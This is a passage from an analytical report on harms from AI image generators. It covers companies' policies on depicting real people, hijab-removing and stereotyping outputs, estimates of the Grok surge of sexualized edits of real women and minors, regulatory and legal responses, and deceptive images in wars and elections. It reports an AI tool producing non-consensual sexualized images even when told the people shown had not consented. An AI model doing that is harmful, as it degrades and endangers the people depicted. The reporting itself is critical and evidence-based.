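The new policy restricts pictures mostly by what they show rather than who is in them, which makes filtering harder. A list of names can block every picture of a senator, but to block only the harmful ones, a system has to distinguish a joke about the senator from a false accusation. The change also affects statistics, because OpenAI would have counted a harmless portrait of a president as a failure in 2023 but as a success after March 2025.

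An opt-out suits famous people with staff who follow such policies. A candidate for a county office may never hear of it, and is also less likely to have journalists debunk a fake. Anyone who opts out has to do so separately with every company that offers the choice, and no opt-out list can restrict open-weight models that people have downloaded.

Other companies have moved in the same direction. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Gemini had been among the most restrictive systems in tests by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, but that after an update in October 2025 it made realistic pictures of Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Taylor Swift. Meta AI and Grok were the least restrictive, and Meta AI refused to depict only one person in the test, Swift.

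A company can also change its practice without announcing it. Stability AI blocked almost no requests for pictures of US leaders until two weeks before the 2024 election. From then until two weeks after the vote, it blocked nearly all requests for pictures of people on the presidential tickets, with no clear change in its written policy.

### Harm that nobody requested

Some harmful pictures come from requests that contain nothing objectionable. OpenAI noted when it filtered its data that the web contains many sexualized pictures of women, and early generators reproduced this pattern. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.4 often drew nudes when the prompt was only a country's name and the word "body".

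Recent figures for explicit images are much lower. In the 2026 experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, a classifier flagged about 1% of the pictures from ordinary prompts. But a classifier for nudity and sexual content would not detect the difference if a generator drew male lawyers in suits and female lawyers in low-cut tops. Most policies permit both pictures. OpenAI's 2026 tests don't measure this milder kind of sexualization either, because they use prompts written to provoke clear violations. A useful test would be to generate many pictures of men and women from the same neutral prompts and ask people to compare the clothing and poses.

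Generators also alter or stereotype people from minorities. Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* tested 25 widely used paid services that generate images or professional headshots by uploading photos of women in hijabs. Twenty-two of them removed the hijab entirely and replaced it with invented hair. The other three gave inconsistent results, sometimes with a distorted or partial head covering. Several of these services may run on the same underlying models, so the 22 failures may share causes, but switching to another service probably wouldn't help a customer.

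AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* describes the opposite error. Given only people's names, the generators it audited systematically drew some women in headscarves and added Turkish, Armenian or Thai flags to other pictures. In both errors, the generator drew a learned stereotype instead of an individual, based either on a name or on the typical business portrait.

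People with visible medical conditions have a similar problem. Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare skin condition, found that AI editing had smoothed away the signs of it in a workplace photo, according to Tech Times' *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026). BBC Wales then tested several AI tools, which removed visible differences from photos.

An output check would pass all of these pictures, because each one is a pleasant portrait of a clothed adult. For an edited photo, the maker could add a check that compares the result with the original to find changes the user didn't request. A missing hijab should be easy to detect this way.

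Stereotypes in newly generated pictures are harder to deal with because no single picture is wrong on its own. If 95 of every 100 engineers a generator draws are men, a check that examines one picture at a time will correctly pass all 100. The maker has to measure the pattern across many pictures and then adjust the model or its prompts. OpenAI and Google tried this, and their corrections put unexpected people in pictures of potato kings and in German uniforms.

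### The case against broader rules

Every rule that would stop the pictures described here would also stop some worthwhile ones. Political satire needs to show recognizable politicians in scenes that never happened, as deceptive fakes do. OpenAI's cartoons are a reasonable compromise for elections, since a reader is unlikely to mistake a drawing for evidence of fraud and a satirist can still make the point. They are less useful to an election office that wants a realistic fake memo to train its staff.

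News and history present the same difficulty. Yang and colleagues found that Gemini already blocks many routine edits to political photos. A broader rule on politics would probably block more. GZERO Media found that Midjourney would draw German soldiers from several wars but left out the swastikas, and predicted that makers of image generators would increasingly sanitize historical pictures or refuse to produce them. A picture of a Nazi rally without Nazi symbols may offend fewer people, but it is a worse illustration for a history lesson. In 2025, Jang argued similarly for allowing such symbols in educational and cultural settings.

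People also disagree about what is offensive, and refusing a request favors one view. Jang cited two requests that OpenAI's models had refused, to make a person in a picture heavier and to make their eyes look more Asian. The refusals implied that there was something wrong with being heavy or looking Asian. A ban on showing Muslim women without a hijab would similarly imply that uncovered hair is degrading, and it would hinder women who have stopped wearing the hijab or who campaign against laws that require it.

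Makers of image generators still disagree with one another on these questions. During the 2024 US election campaign, two or more image services rarely blocked the same prompt in the same period.

These objections are strong against rules that protect viewers from offence. They are much weaker when someone alters a photo of a private person, because that person, unlike a passing viewer, has an interest in how others depict her. An artist can paint an unveiled woman without using a stranger's face, and Odoul could have made his argument about French liberty with an invented face. Politicians are a harder case because a fake can seriously harm them too, but the public has a legitimate interest in mocking them.

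## Sexual images of real people: mass generation compared with skilled editing

People faked nude pictures of others long before image generators existed. The table compares three methods: editing photos by hand, using the face-swapping software that spread online from 2017, and using a current generator whose safeguards are missing or have failed. The times and costs are rough estimates.

| | By hand | Face-swapping software, 2017 | Current generator |
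|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Practised retouching | Running the software and fixing its mistakes | Typing a sentence |
| Time | Hours per picture | Many hours to prepare each new face | Seconds |
| Cost | Editing software, or a retoucher's fee | A computer with a good graphics card | Nothing, or a monthly subscription |
| Possible victims | Anyone with a suitable photo, one picture at a time | Mostly people with hundreds of pictures online | Anyone with one photo |
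| Who else could refuse | A hired retoucher, if there was one | Nobody | The company that runs the generator |

Faking a picture of a classmate by hand took skill and a few hours, which would have discouraged most people acting on impulse. Face-swapping software automated more of the editing, but it had to learn each face from many pictures, so it mainly threatened famous people. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that one of the largest forums for such fakes hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. Those videos showed only 3,800 people, an average of about 11 videos each. A current generator can work from a single photo, so having few pictures online no longer protects anyone.

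The last row is the only one in which the generator looks safer than the face-swapping software of 2017, and that holds only for closed generators, whose operators can refuse a request. Nobody can refuse a person who runs face-swapping software or a downloaded model at home.

A retoucher's decision to accept or refuse a job affected one customer, while an image generator's company sets rules for all its users. When the company tightens a rule, it stops all of them within hours, but when it gets a rule wrong, all of them can make the images until it notices.

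### Expected number of harmful images

If each request produces one image, the number of harmful images is the product of three things:

expected harmful images = images made × share of requests that are harmful × share of those that get through

In September 2026 OpenAI said that people made more than 3 billion images a week with its tools. Suppose that 0.1% of requests were harmful and 1% of those got past the checks:

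3,000,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 30,000 images a week

Both percentages are invented, so this illustration does not estimate what OpenAI's users receive. At November's 4 billion images a week, the same percentages would give 40,000, even though the checks would be no worse.

Filters affect only the third number. Ease of use raises the first two, because people make more pictures when each takes seconds, and some make pictures they wouldn't have made if each took an evening. Payment, daily limits, bans and the threat of prosecution also affect the first two.

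### What Grok's image tool allowed

xAI's chatbot Grok is the best-documented case of a central service failing for everyone at once. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes how the tool worked. (PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses, and X Corp. runs the social network X.)

Pictures made with Grok inside X, or through its separate app and website, stayed private unless the user shared them. People could also tag the @Grok account in a conversation on X, and it replied there, so those pictures were public by default. A user could reply to a woman's holiday photo and ask @Grok to change her clothes, and the altered picture would appear beneath the original, where she and her followers could see it.

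The account had been able to edit photos since about April 2025. In July xAI introduced a model that preserved people's faces more accurately. On 23 and 24 December X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures, including other people's. The button took the user to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it on X.

X and xAI told the commissioner that they learned of the problem and began investigating on 28 December. The same day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualized image of two girls.

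Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, according to Conger and colleagues. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that date and more than 4.4 million, 14 times as many, in the nine days from it. The account had been able to make such edits for eight months without a surge on this scale, so the new button and the publicity probably mattered more than any advance in the technology.

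### How many images were sexualized

Several groups estimated how many of these public images were sexualized. Conger and colleagues collected 525,000 of the public images. One AI model picked out images of women, another judged whether those were sexual, and people checked some of the results.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, analyzed a random sample of 20,000 images with the help of AI. It classified 12,995 of them as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH counted an image as sexualized if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

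AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers a slightly earlier period. The Paris-based non-profit found that 81% of the people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis, appeared to be women.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Sample 1–7 January, total 31 December–8 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
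| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualized images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65% | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | None |

Differences in definition explain much more of the gap between 41% and 65% than chance does. The New York Times left out men and aimed for a conservative figure, while CCDH counted everyone and included ordinary swimwear. With a random sample of 20,000, chance would move CCDH's percentage by less than one point either way.

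Errors by the AI models could also affect AI Forensics' percentages. The organization checked them by having people look at 100 images, according to its *Flash Report*. A check that small can reveal a large error but could easily miss an error of five or ten percentage points.

Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, used a different method for a fourth estimate. Oh tracked the account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour. The New York Times' total works out at about 8,300 an hour and CCDH's at about 11,400, so the three rates are similar in scale. But Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized, according to TechSpot, a much higher share than in the other estimates.

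Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found a much lower rate of about one non-consensual sexualized image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Copyleaks called this figure conservative, and it looked only at the images it could observe on the first day of the surge.

The estimates are least certain for sexualized images of children, the most serious category. CCDH identified 101 in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, even if CCDH judged every age correctly. Reviewers at AI Forensics checked the images that an AI model had labelled as showing someone 18 or younger and identified 30 of young girls or women in minimal attire. Its sample was about the same size, so its rate was less than a third of CCDH's. However, the two groups used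 different definitions, and most of AI Forensics' images came from before the surge.

These figures do not count victims or non-consensual images. CCDH cautioned that it did not examine the original photos or prompts, or determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some users altered photos of themselves, as Musk had. Other pictures may have shown invented people, or people already in swimwear in the original photo.

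Even if only one in 20 of the New York Times' 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not agreed, that would be 90,000 images in nine days. The forum for face-swapped videos took years to collect 43,000. Its videos were generally more explicit, so the comparison covers quantity, not severity.

Grok posted about 3.4 million images a week during the surge, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI's tools were producing in September. OpenAI would match Grok's weekly number of sexualized images if about one in 2,100 of its images were sexualized. A large service can therefore do as much harm as a small one with a far lower failure rate.

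The estimates also leave out everything made in private. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to count harmful images made with its app and website.

### xAI's restrictions

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What remained available |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Only paying users could get images from the @Grok account | The edit button, app and website, for everyone |
| 14 January | The account stopped putting real people in revealing clothing | The app and website |
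| By 19 March | Only subscribers could use the image tool in the app and website | The same tool, for subscribers |

Conger and colleagues report that the first restriction greatly reduced the number of images. The share showing people in minimal attire also fell, from more than half at the end of December to close to 10% by 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics figures cited by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada.

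Most of that fall came before the 14 January rule could have had much effect. A payment requirement also doesn't fully explain it, because it turns away people with harmless requests too. Perhaps paying users were more cautious because X knew who they were, or the trend was fading, or xAI had already tightened its filters without announcing it, but the figures don't show which of these explanations is right.

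After 14 January the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in other swimwear, and the app and website continued to produce sexual content in private. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reports that nine Reuters reporters then tried dozens of prompts and Grok still produced sexualized images. Grok did this even when the reporters wrote that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A prompt check that applied a written policy on consent should have caught those requests easily, because the user had stated the lack of consent, which a photo can't show.

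In June WIRED looked through hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualized images and videos of famous women, including a member of the US Congress. Some were photorealistic and some showed full nudity, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The material disappeared after WIRED asked about it. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked WIRED's requests for similar images, while Gemini rejected one request and produced an image for another.

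WIRED's links were not a random sample, so "dozens" can't be used to calculate a rate or compared with January's totals. Researchers told the magazine that the new filters appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people, and such images had become noticeably rarer on X. Some users of AI deepfake forums complained that the tool had become too strict, which suggests that the filters were stopping at least some of these users.

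The Canadian commissioner concluded on 11 June that X and xAI had added several layers of safeguards by then but had not shown that they worked. The companies disagreed with the findings and said they were taking all reasonable steps. They could have settled the dispute by publishing how often harmful images still got through for a stated set of requests, as OpenAI does, though even those rates would provide little information about photos of private people.

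### Blocks and investigations

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, ten days after Musk's post. Malaysia followed on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. All three restored access within about three weeks, after X or xAI promised or introduced safety measures. A national block is the bluntest way to limit the number of images, since it also stops all the harmless ones, but these blocks took effect while the surge was still recent.

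Investigations took much longer. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened one into X on 12 January. By 14 October it was still gathering evidence and had not issued even provisional findings, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had dropped the parts of the case about children seeing pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks, and was concentrating on illegal content.

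California's attorney general, the data protection authorities of Britain and Ireland, and the European Commission also opened investigations between mid-January and mid-February. Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. Irish police had 244 investigations related to Grok by early March, roughly half of them about child sexual abuse material.

Canada's commissioner reached a finding in just under five months. X and xAI had argued, among other things, that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, and that the person who writes the prompt is the one using the personal information. The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, ran it and offered it commercially. In effect, a company that can refuse a request shares responsibility for the result. That reasoning would not apply to the publisher of a photo editor.

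Private and state lawsuits also followed. Three teenagers in Tennessee sued xAI in March over sexual images that a user had made from their photos. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February, alleging that it misled consumers about Grok's safety. Virginia also alleges that the company saw weak safeguards as a way to make more money (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). X replied that users had deliberately broken its rules and that it had acted promptly. SpaceX had told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for Grok-related legal liabilities.

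### What hotline reports count

User reports give a much smaller number than the samples do. X, which has about 8.8 million daily users in Canada, told the Canadian commissioner that as of 6 March it had removed 126 posts because of reports from users there about CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery. A post is counted only if someone sees it, recognizes it as a violation and reports it, and X agrees.

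The Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline for child sexual abuse material whose hash list LAION used, said that people had made sexual images of children with Grok's app, according to Indicator. This finding concerns the private part of the service, which the samples from X missed. It confirms that such images exist, but it also can't show how common they are, because a hotline knows only about material that people report or its analysts find.

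In the United States, NCMEC's totals can greatly overstate the problem of AI-generated abuse images. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the "Generative AI" box ticked on its reporting form. Newspapers, senators and researchers took this as a sudden surge in such images.

But Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon's scans of its training data, so at least 78% of the total involved no AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, had interviewed NCMEC staff and technology companies about the form.

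Companies tick the same box whether a user generated an abuse image, typed a request for one without getting it, or uploaded a known image as part of a prompt. They also tick it when they find an old image in their training data. The form has a space for an explanation, but a company that files reports automatically may leave it empty. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had begun modernizing the system to allow more detailed reports, but that the reports would still depend on what companies chose to include.

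NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025, according to ThreatCluster's *NCMEC reports surge in child exploitation linked to AI*. Excluding Amazon's reports, about 400,000 were connected with generative AI, still six times as many as in 2024. Some of the increase may reflect better detection or more companies marking reports as AI-related. These 400,000 reports also include both successful generation and requests that a filter blocked, so a company with good filters could send more reports than one with none.

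Poor reports also leave investigators unable to act. NCMEC said that more than 90% of xAI's reports lacked the information needed to make them useful, according to Dupré. xAI told Senator Grassley that after hearing this criticism in late 2025, it resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with fuller information. It also said that all its reports in 2026 include names, email addresses and phone numbers where it has them. NCMEC has since said that xAI and the seven other companies Grassley questioned have significantly improved their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

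The figure of 28,255 counts users rather than images, and xAI doesn't say what each of them did, but it shows that the company could link tens of thousands of suspected violations to particular accounts. Nobody can do that for a model running on someone's own computer, so abuse with downloaded models reaches the hotlines only when the images turn up elsewhere.

### Limits on volume

A filter has to classify each picture as harmful or not, which is difficult when the harm depends on consent. Limits on the number of pictures generated avoid this problem because they apply to everyone, whatever the pictures show. They rely on delay, cost or exposure deterring harmful use more than ordinary use.

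Requiring payment turns away casual users and usually gives the company a name or bank card to connect with the account, but the company also earns money from the people who continue. On 8 January, X restricted image generation to paying subscribers but did not prohibit the harmful edits.

Daily limits slow users down. If a harmful request gets through 1% of the time, cutting a user's attempts from 100 a day to 10 lowers the chance of at least one success on the first day from 63% to just under 10%. At 10 attempts a day, the chance still rises to about half within a week.

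Bans help more if the filter is good. If the company suspends an account after three blocked requests, the same user has only about a 3% chance of getting a harmful picture before losing the account. Requiring payment makes bans more effective, because replacing the account then costs money.

This reasoning depends on the 1% figure. During the surge, Grok seems to have produced images for a large share of harmful requests, so a limit of ten pictures a day would have allowed up to ten harmful ones, and there would have been few blocked requests to trigger a ban. A daily limit works best against mass production and does little for a person whose harasser wants only one picture. The published estimates don't show whether Grok's images came mainly from a few busy accounts or from many people making one or two each.

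xAI has also tried deterrence. In July it sued a man who, it alleges, used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported. A lawsuit reaches one user long after the pictures exist, but it may discourage others if they believe the company can identify them. It also supports xAI's position that the fault lies with users.

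A maker can limit how pictures spread as well as how many it produces. If @Grok had sent each edited photo privately to the user who requested it, anyone who wanted to share one would have had to post it under their own name, and many might have hesitated. X could also have let people switch off the edit button for their own photos. Neither change would have required a classifier. But private delivery hides abuse from outsiders, who could measure the January surge only because the pictures were public.

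### Laws on removal and on undressing tools

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

The law helps victims only after a picture is published, and they have to find it and file a request. At the average rate the New York Times found, Grok would have posted another 400,000 sexualized images of women in any 48 hours. Many of the pictures showed women in bikinis, which the law's definition of intimate imagery generally doesn't cover.

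British law puts more of the burden on platforms. They must take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering intimate image abuse, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or payment companies and advertisers to stop doing business with it. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

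These duties apply more to sharing images than to creating them. Ofcom could not investigate Grok's separate app and website for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover that form of generation, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom's powers covered an image that @Grok posted on X, but not the same image if a user made it in the app and kept it.

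In January, the government moved to close part of that gap by announcing that it would bring into force an offence of creating non-consensual intimate images. It also confirmed plans to ban nudification tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* notes that the planned ban raised doubts about whether it would cover general-purpose systems such as Grok.

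A ban on tools designed to undress people in photos is easy to apply to an app that does nothing else, but it would not cover a general image editor. Extending the ban to any tool capable of it would cover nearly every image editor, including the ones retouchers used before AI. A workable rule for general systems probably has to require safeguards instead, such as making a company test whether its product will undress people and fix it if it does.

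Lawmakers also disagree about which images the law should cover. In Canada, members of parliament amended a criminal justice bill this spring so that its offences would cover AI-generated and "nearly nude" images. They voted down a broader proposal to cover images of people in sexualized or humiliating contexts, such as wearing transparent swimwear or covered in bruises, although Grok had produced images of both kinds.

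### Older abuse, other tools and lawful images

Sexual abuse with altered photos, including on X, began long before Grok. Apps for undressing women in photos appeared around 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) describes the Grok surge as part of a years-long history of abuse on X. Image generators therefore did not create the wish to make such pictures.

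People wanted such images throughout 2025 and had tools to make them. Yet according to Oh's figures, the five leading deepfake websites together produced only about 80 an hour in early January, while Grok produced 6,700. A sudden rise in interest doesn't explain a rate 84 times as high. Most of Grok's users had presumably never visited a deepfake site, and they made these images because the tool was free, needed only a one-sentence request, and was available beneath photos they were already looking at.

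It is harder to know what these users do when a company blocks them. Some will move to other tools, which are easy to find. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes someone on X asking readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. Others can download variants of open-weight models that imitate a particular person. If everyone moved, the restrictions on Grok would only have made the abuse less visible.

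Nobody has measured the total across all tools before and after January, so the evidence on this point is indirect. Researchers noticed fewer such images on X, where they did some of their worst damage because victims and their acquaintances saw them. The impulsiveness that made the surge so large also suggests that many participants would not install software or pay a specialist site. A determined harasser probably would, so blocking is more reliable at reducing the number of victims than at protecting any particular person.

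Another objection, that many of the counted images were lawful, is correct. In most countries it isn't a crime to make a picture of an adult in a bikini. The New York Times and CCDH counted sexualized images, not offences, so their studies can't be used to find the number of crimes. Headlines about millions of "nonconsensual" images also go beyond the data.

A lawful picture can still harm the person in it. One woman who found a sexualized picture of herself on X demanded its removal and wrote that she had never given permission. Whether the picture met a legal definition of intimacy would have made little difference to her. xAI later prohibited many of these lawful pictures, which suggests that it didn't consider legality a sufficient standard either.

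## Deceptive images: how much volume and ease matter

A fake nude can hurt the person it shows even if nobody believes it is real. A fake photo of a bombed street does most of its harm through people who see it and believe it, so counting the images that get past a filter isn't enough to estimate the harm:

number of deceptions = fakes published × average viewers per fake × share of viewers who believe it

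Generators greatly increase the number of fake images, but the number of views each one gets may fall in response. Suppose 100 fakes about a war get a million views, an average of 10,000 each. If generators raise the number of fakes to 1,000 and people spend no more time looking at them, the average falls to 1,000 views and the number of deceptions stays the same. Deceptions increase only if the new fakes attract extra attention or are more convincing than the old ones.

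### Scale, realism and efficiency

In its 2023 safety document for DALL·E 3, OpenAI wrote that an image generator could change the scale, realism and efficiency of deception, but that the risk also depends greatly on context and on how people distribute the images. The company had seen no large-scale use of DALL·E 2 for misinformation, but thought this could change as generated images became more photorealistic.

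Scale lets one person publish many variants, which helps because most posts get little attention and a few get a great deal. If one fake in 1,000 spreads widely, a person who publishes 500 different ones has about a 39% chance that at least one will. This advantage shrinks when many people do the same, because they compete for the same viewers.

If a fake takes ten seconds to make instead of an hour of editing, it may also be worth making for only a few cents. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which collects the work of fact-checking organizations across Europe, found AI-generated videos of floods in Nepal and Tibet and of a volcanic eruption in Indonesia. People probably shared them to earn money from views, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026).

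Efficient image generation lets people respond quickly to events. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Thompson (2026) reported in *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online* that by 13 March the New York Times had identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos of the war. Corrections are slower. On X, volunteers write Community Notes that add context to misleading posts. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites earlier findings that these notes have usually appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has occurred, and that 91% of posts with a proposed note never show one.

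Generators also make it practical to fake pictures for a small audience, which few people would have paid a skilled editor to do. EDMO's examples include a crowd of Indians supposedly arriving at Zagreb airport and, in Slovenia, a boy holding a rosary beside a political party's slogan.

People who know that convincing fakes exist can also dismiss real photos as fake. Researchers call the benefit to anyone with something to hide the "liar's dividend". In March, for example, a rumour spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. People shared real footage of him and falsely described it as AI-generated, according to EDMO's *Disinformation About the US–Israel War on Iran* (2026).

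### Limited demand and attention

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown, mainly because demand limits misinformation more than supply does. False stories were already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user consumed very few. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumed most of them and could already find as many as they wanted.

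Attention is limited too, so most additional fakes will go unseen. The expensive part is reaching people, and a generator doesn't make that cheaper.

The three researchers also doubt that greater realism matters much. Photo-editing software has long let people make convincing fakes, but many don't bother, perhaps because a polished picture can seem less authentic than a rough one. Generators may also help reliable news organizations. Because people see far more reliable news than misinformation, the researchers estimate that to tip the balance, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news. The liar's dividend also predates current generators. Donald Trump questioned whether the "Access Hollywood" recording of him was authentic in 2017.

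The argument about demand is convincing for committed partisans but less so for breaking news. In the first days of a war, many people who don't want misinformation look for pictures, and there may be few real ones. Cesarini notes in *Flooding reality* that disinformation shifts towards the events that attract most public attention. A generator can supply pictures when demand exceeds the supply of real ones.

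National averages are also a poor guide to what happens in a school or a county election, where one believable fake could reach most of the people involved. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with strong news media. In Brazil, the founder of the fact-checking organization Lupa now considers AI manipulation a permanent feature of online disinformation, according to Agência Brasil (2026).

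Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that the large effects many people had predicted did not occur in the 2024 elections, an early test, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Generators have improved considerably since then, so this result is better evidence about the role of demand than about how realistic fakes are today.

### What fact-checkers found up to 2023

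If simple tricks already deceive people, an image generator adds less harm. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such tricks were. Most of the researchers worked for Google, which makes image generators, but they published their data.

Over two years, 83 trained raters examined 135,838 English-language fact-checks from 166 websites. The oldest dated from the mid-1990s, but most were from after 2016. For each fact-check, the raters first decided whether the claim depended on an image, video or recording, that is, whether it would be weaker or meaningless without it. About 80% of recent claims depended on such media.

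The raters then sorted the manipulated images into three groups:

- Context manipulations present a picture, often unaltered, with a false account of what it shows.
- Text-based images carry the false claim mainly in words.
- Content manipulations change or invent the picture itself, by editing or with AI.

Context manipulations were the most common group throughout, and content manipulations were the rarest. Simple methods still accounted for most of the images when the study ended in November 2023. In more than half of the context manipulations, the false caption was part of the image, so it spread whenever someone shared the image.

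AI-generated images were a tiny share until early 2023 and then rose fast. By the end they were nearly as common as each of the two leading kinds of content manipulation, ordinary photo editing and altered text. Content manipulations were the rarest of the three groups of manipulated images. If the groups didn't overlap, content manipulations made up less than a third of manipulated images, and AI images made up less than a third of those, or at most about 11% of all manipulated images.

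Some of the rise reflected fact-checkers' interest. In early 2023, several organizations often checked the same AI image, such as one of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, so the researchers counted each image once when they calculated the shares. During the rise, the share of misinformation that relied on images continued to fall as video became more popular. This suggests that AI images partly replaced other fakes instead of adding to them, though the total number of fakes could have grown even as the share fell.

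Generators of that period were poor at rendering text, a weakness that current ones have largely lost. This mattered because about 80% of the misleading images in the study contained text. In 2023, OpenAI's testers found that other software was still better than DALL·E 3 for faking official documents, but the Brennan Center found that current generators can make fake government memos. Dufour and colleagues had already found that fake official documents were surprisingly common and becoming more so, which makes this one of the areas where AI fakes are most likely to become more common.

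### Wars, disasters and elections since 2025

EDMO's monthly counts are the best regular update. They cover images, video and other material that people created or altered with AI.

| Month | Fact-checking articles | Involving AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| February 2026 | 1,253 | 211 | 17% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
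| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

The October share was a record (EDMO, 2025), and EDMO (2026) reported another record in December. The share reached 20% in January and again in March, but fell to about 11% in May. In June it rose by four percentage points, probably because of a trend for AI-generated videos of football fans at the World Cup, according to EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026).

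Fact-checkers published 210 articles involving AI in October 2025 and 210 in June 2026. These made up a larger share of their articles in June only because they published fewer articles overall.

The March figures give some support to the argument about rapid response. In February, the AI material had included false content about Ukrainian athletes at the Winter Olympics, according to EDMO (2026). When the war with Iran began, the number of articles involving AI rose by 60%, from 211 to 338, while the number of other articles rose by 30%, from 1,042 to 1,352. The other articles still accounted for most of the increase.

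Much of the other material was simple. Four days after the war began, Chopra (2026) reported in *'Narrative war'* that people were sharing old images and passing off video game footage as missile strikes. Some of the game footage came from the military simulator Arma 3 (Euronews, 2026). Reusing an old photo is as quick as generating a new image, but a generator has the advantage when no suitable photo exists, as with the fake pictures of an Israeli battalion surrendering to Hezbollah.

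ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) gives a higher figure for March, when 313 of 943 fact-checked claims from around the world (33%) involved AI. The classification appears to be automated, so the exact share is uncertain. Even in this sample, the most common type of claim used old media in a new context.

EDMO's percentages aren't directly comparable with the 11% ceiling for 2023, because they also include video and claims without a picture. If 80% of the March claims involved media, as in the earlier study, AI appeared in roughly a quarter of those claims. AI has become a much larger part of visual misinformation since 2023, but it hasn't replaced the older methods.

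None of these counts measures the total volume of fakes. Fact-checkers can write only so many articles, and they choose the claims that spread or interest them. If the number of fakes on the internet grew tenfold, the number of articles might hardly change.

The best figures for the 2026 US midterms concern advertisements. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 ads with AI-generated material, most of which didn't disclose it. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and put their Democratic opponents in invented scenes. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) found that a conservative nonprofit's AI-generated ads in Texas misrepresented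 the Senate candidate's words and positions.

If the two national figures cover the same ads, spending averaged about $600,000 per ad. Generating the pictures costs very little, so nearly all of this money presumably paid for audiences. That fits the argument that reaching people is the expensive part. It also shows that cheap generation can matter a great deal to someone who has already paid for an audience.

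Outside advertising, NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms by 26 October, according to EconoTimes. The count doesn't separate AI-generated claims from others, so it can't show how much generators contributed.

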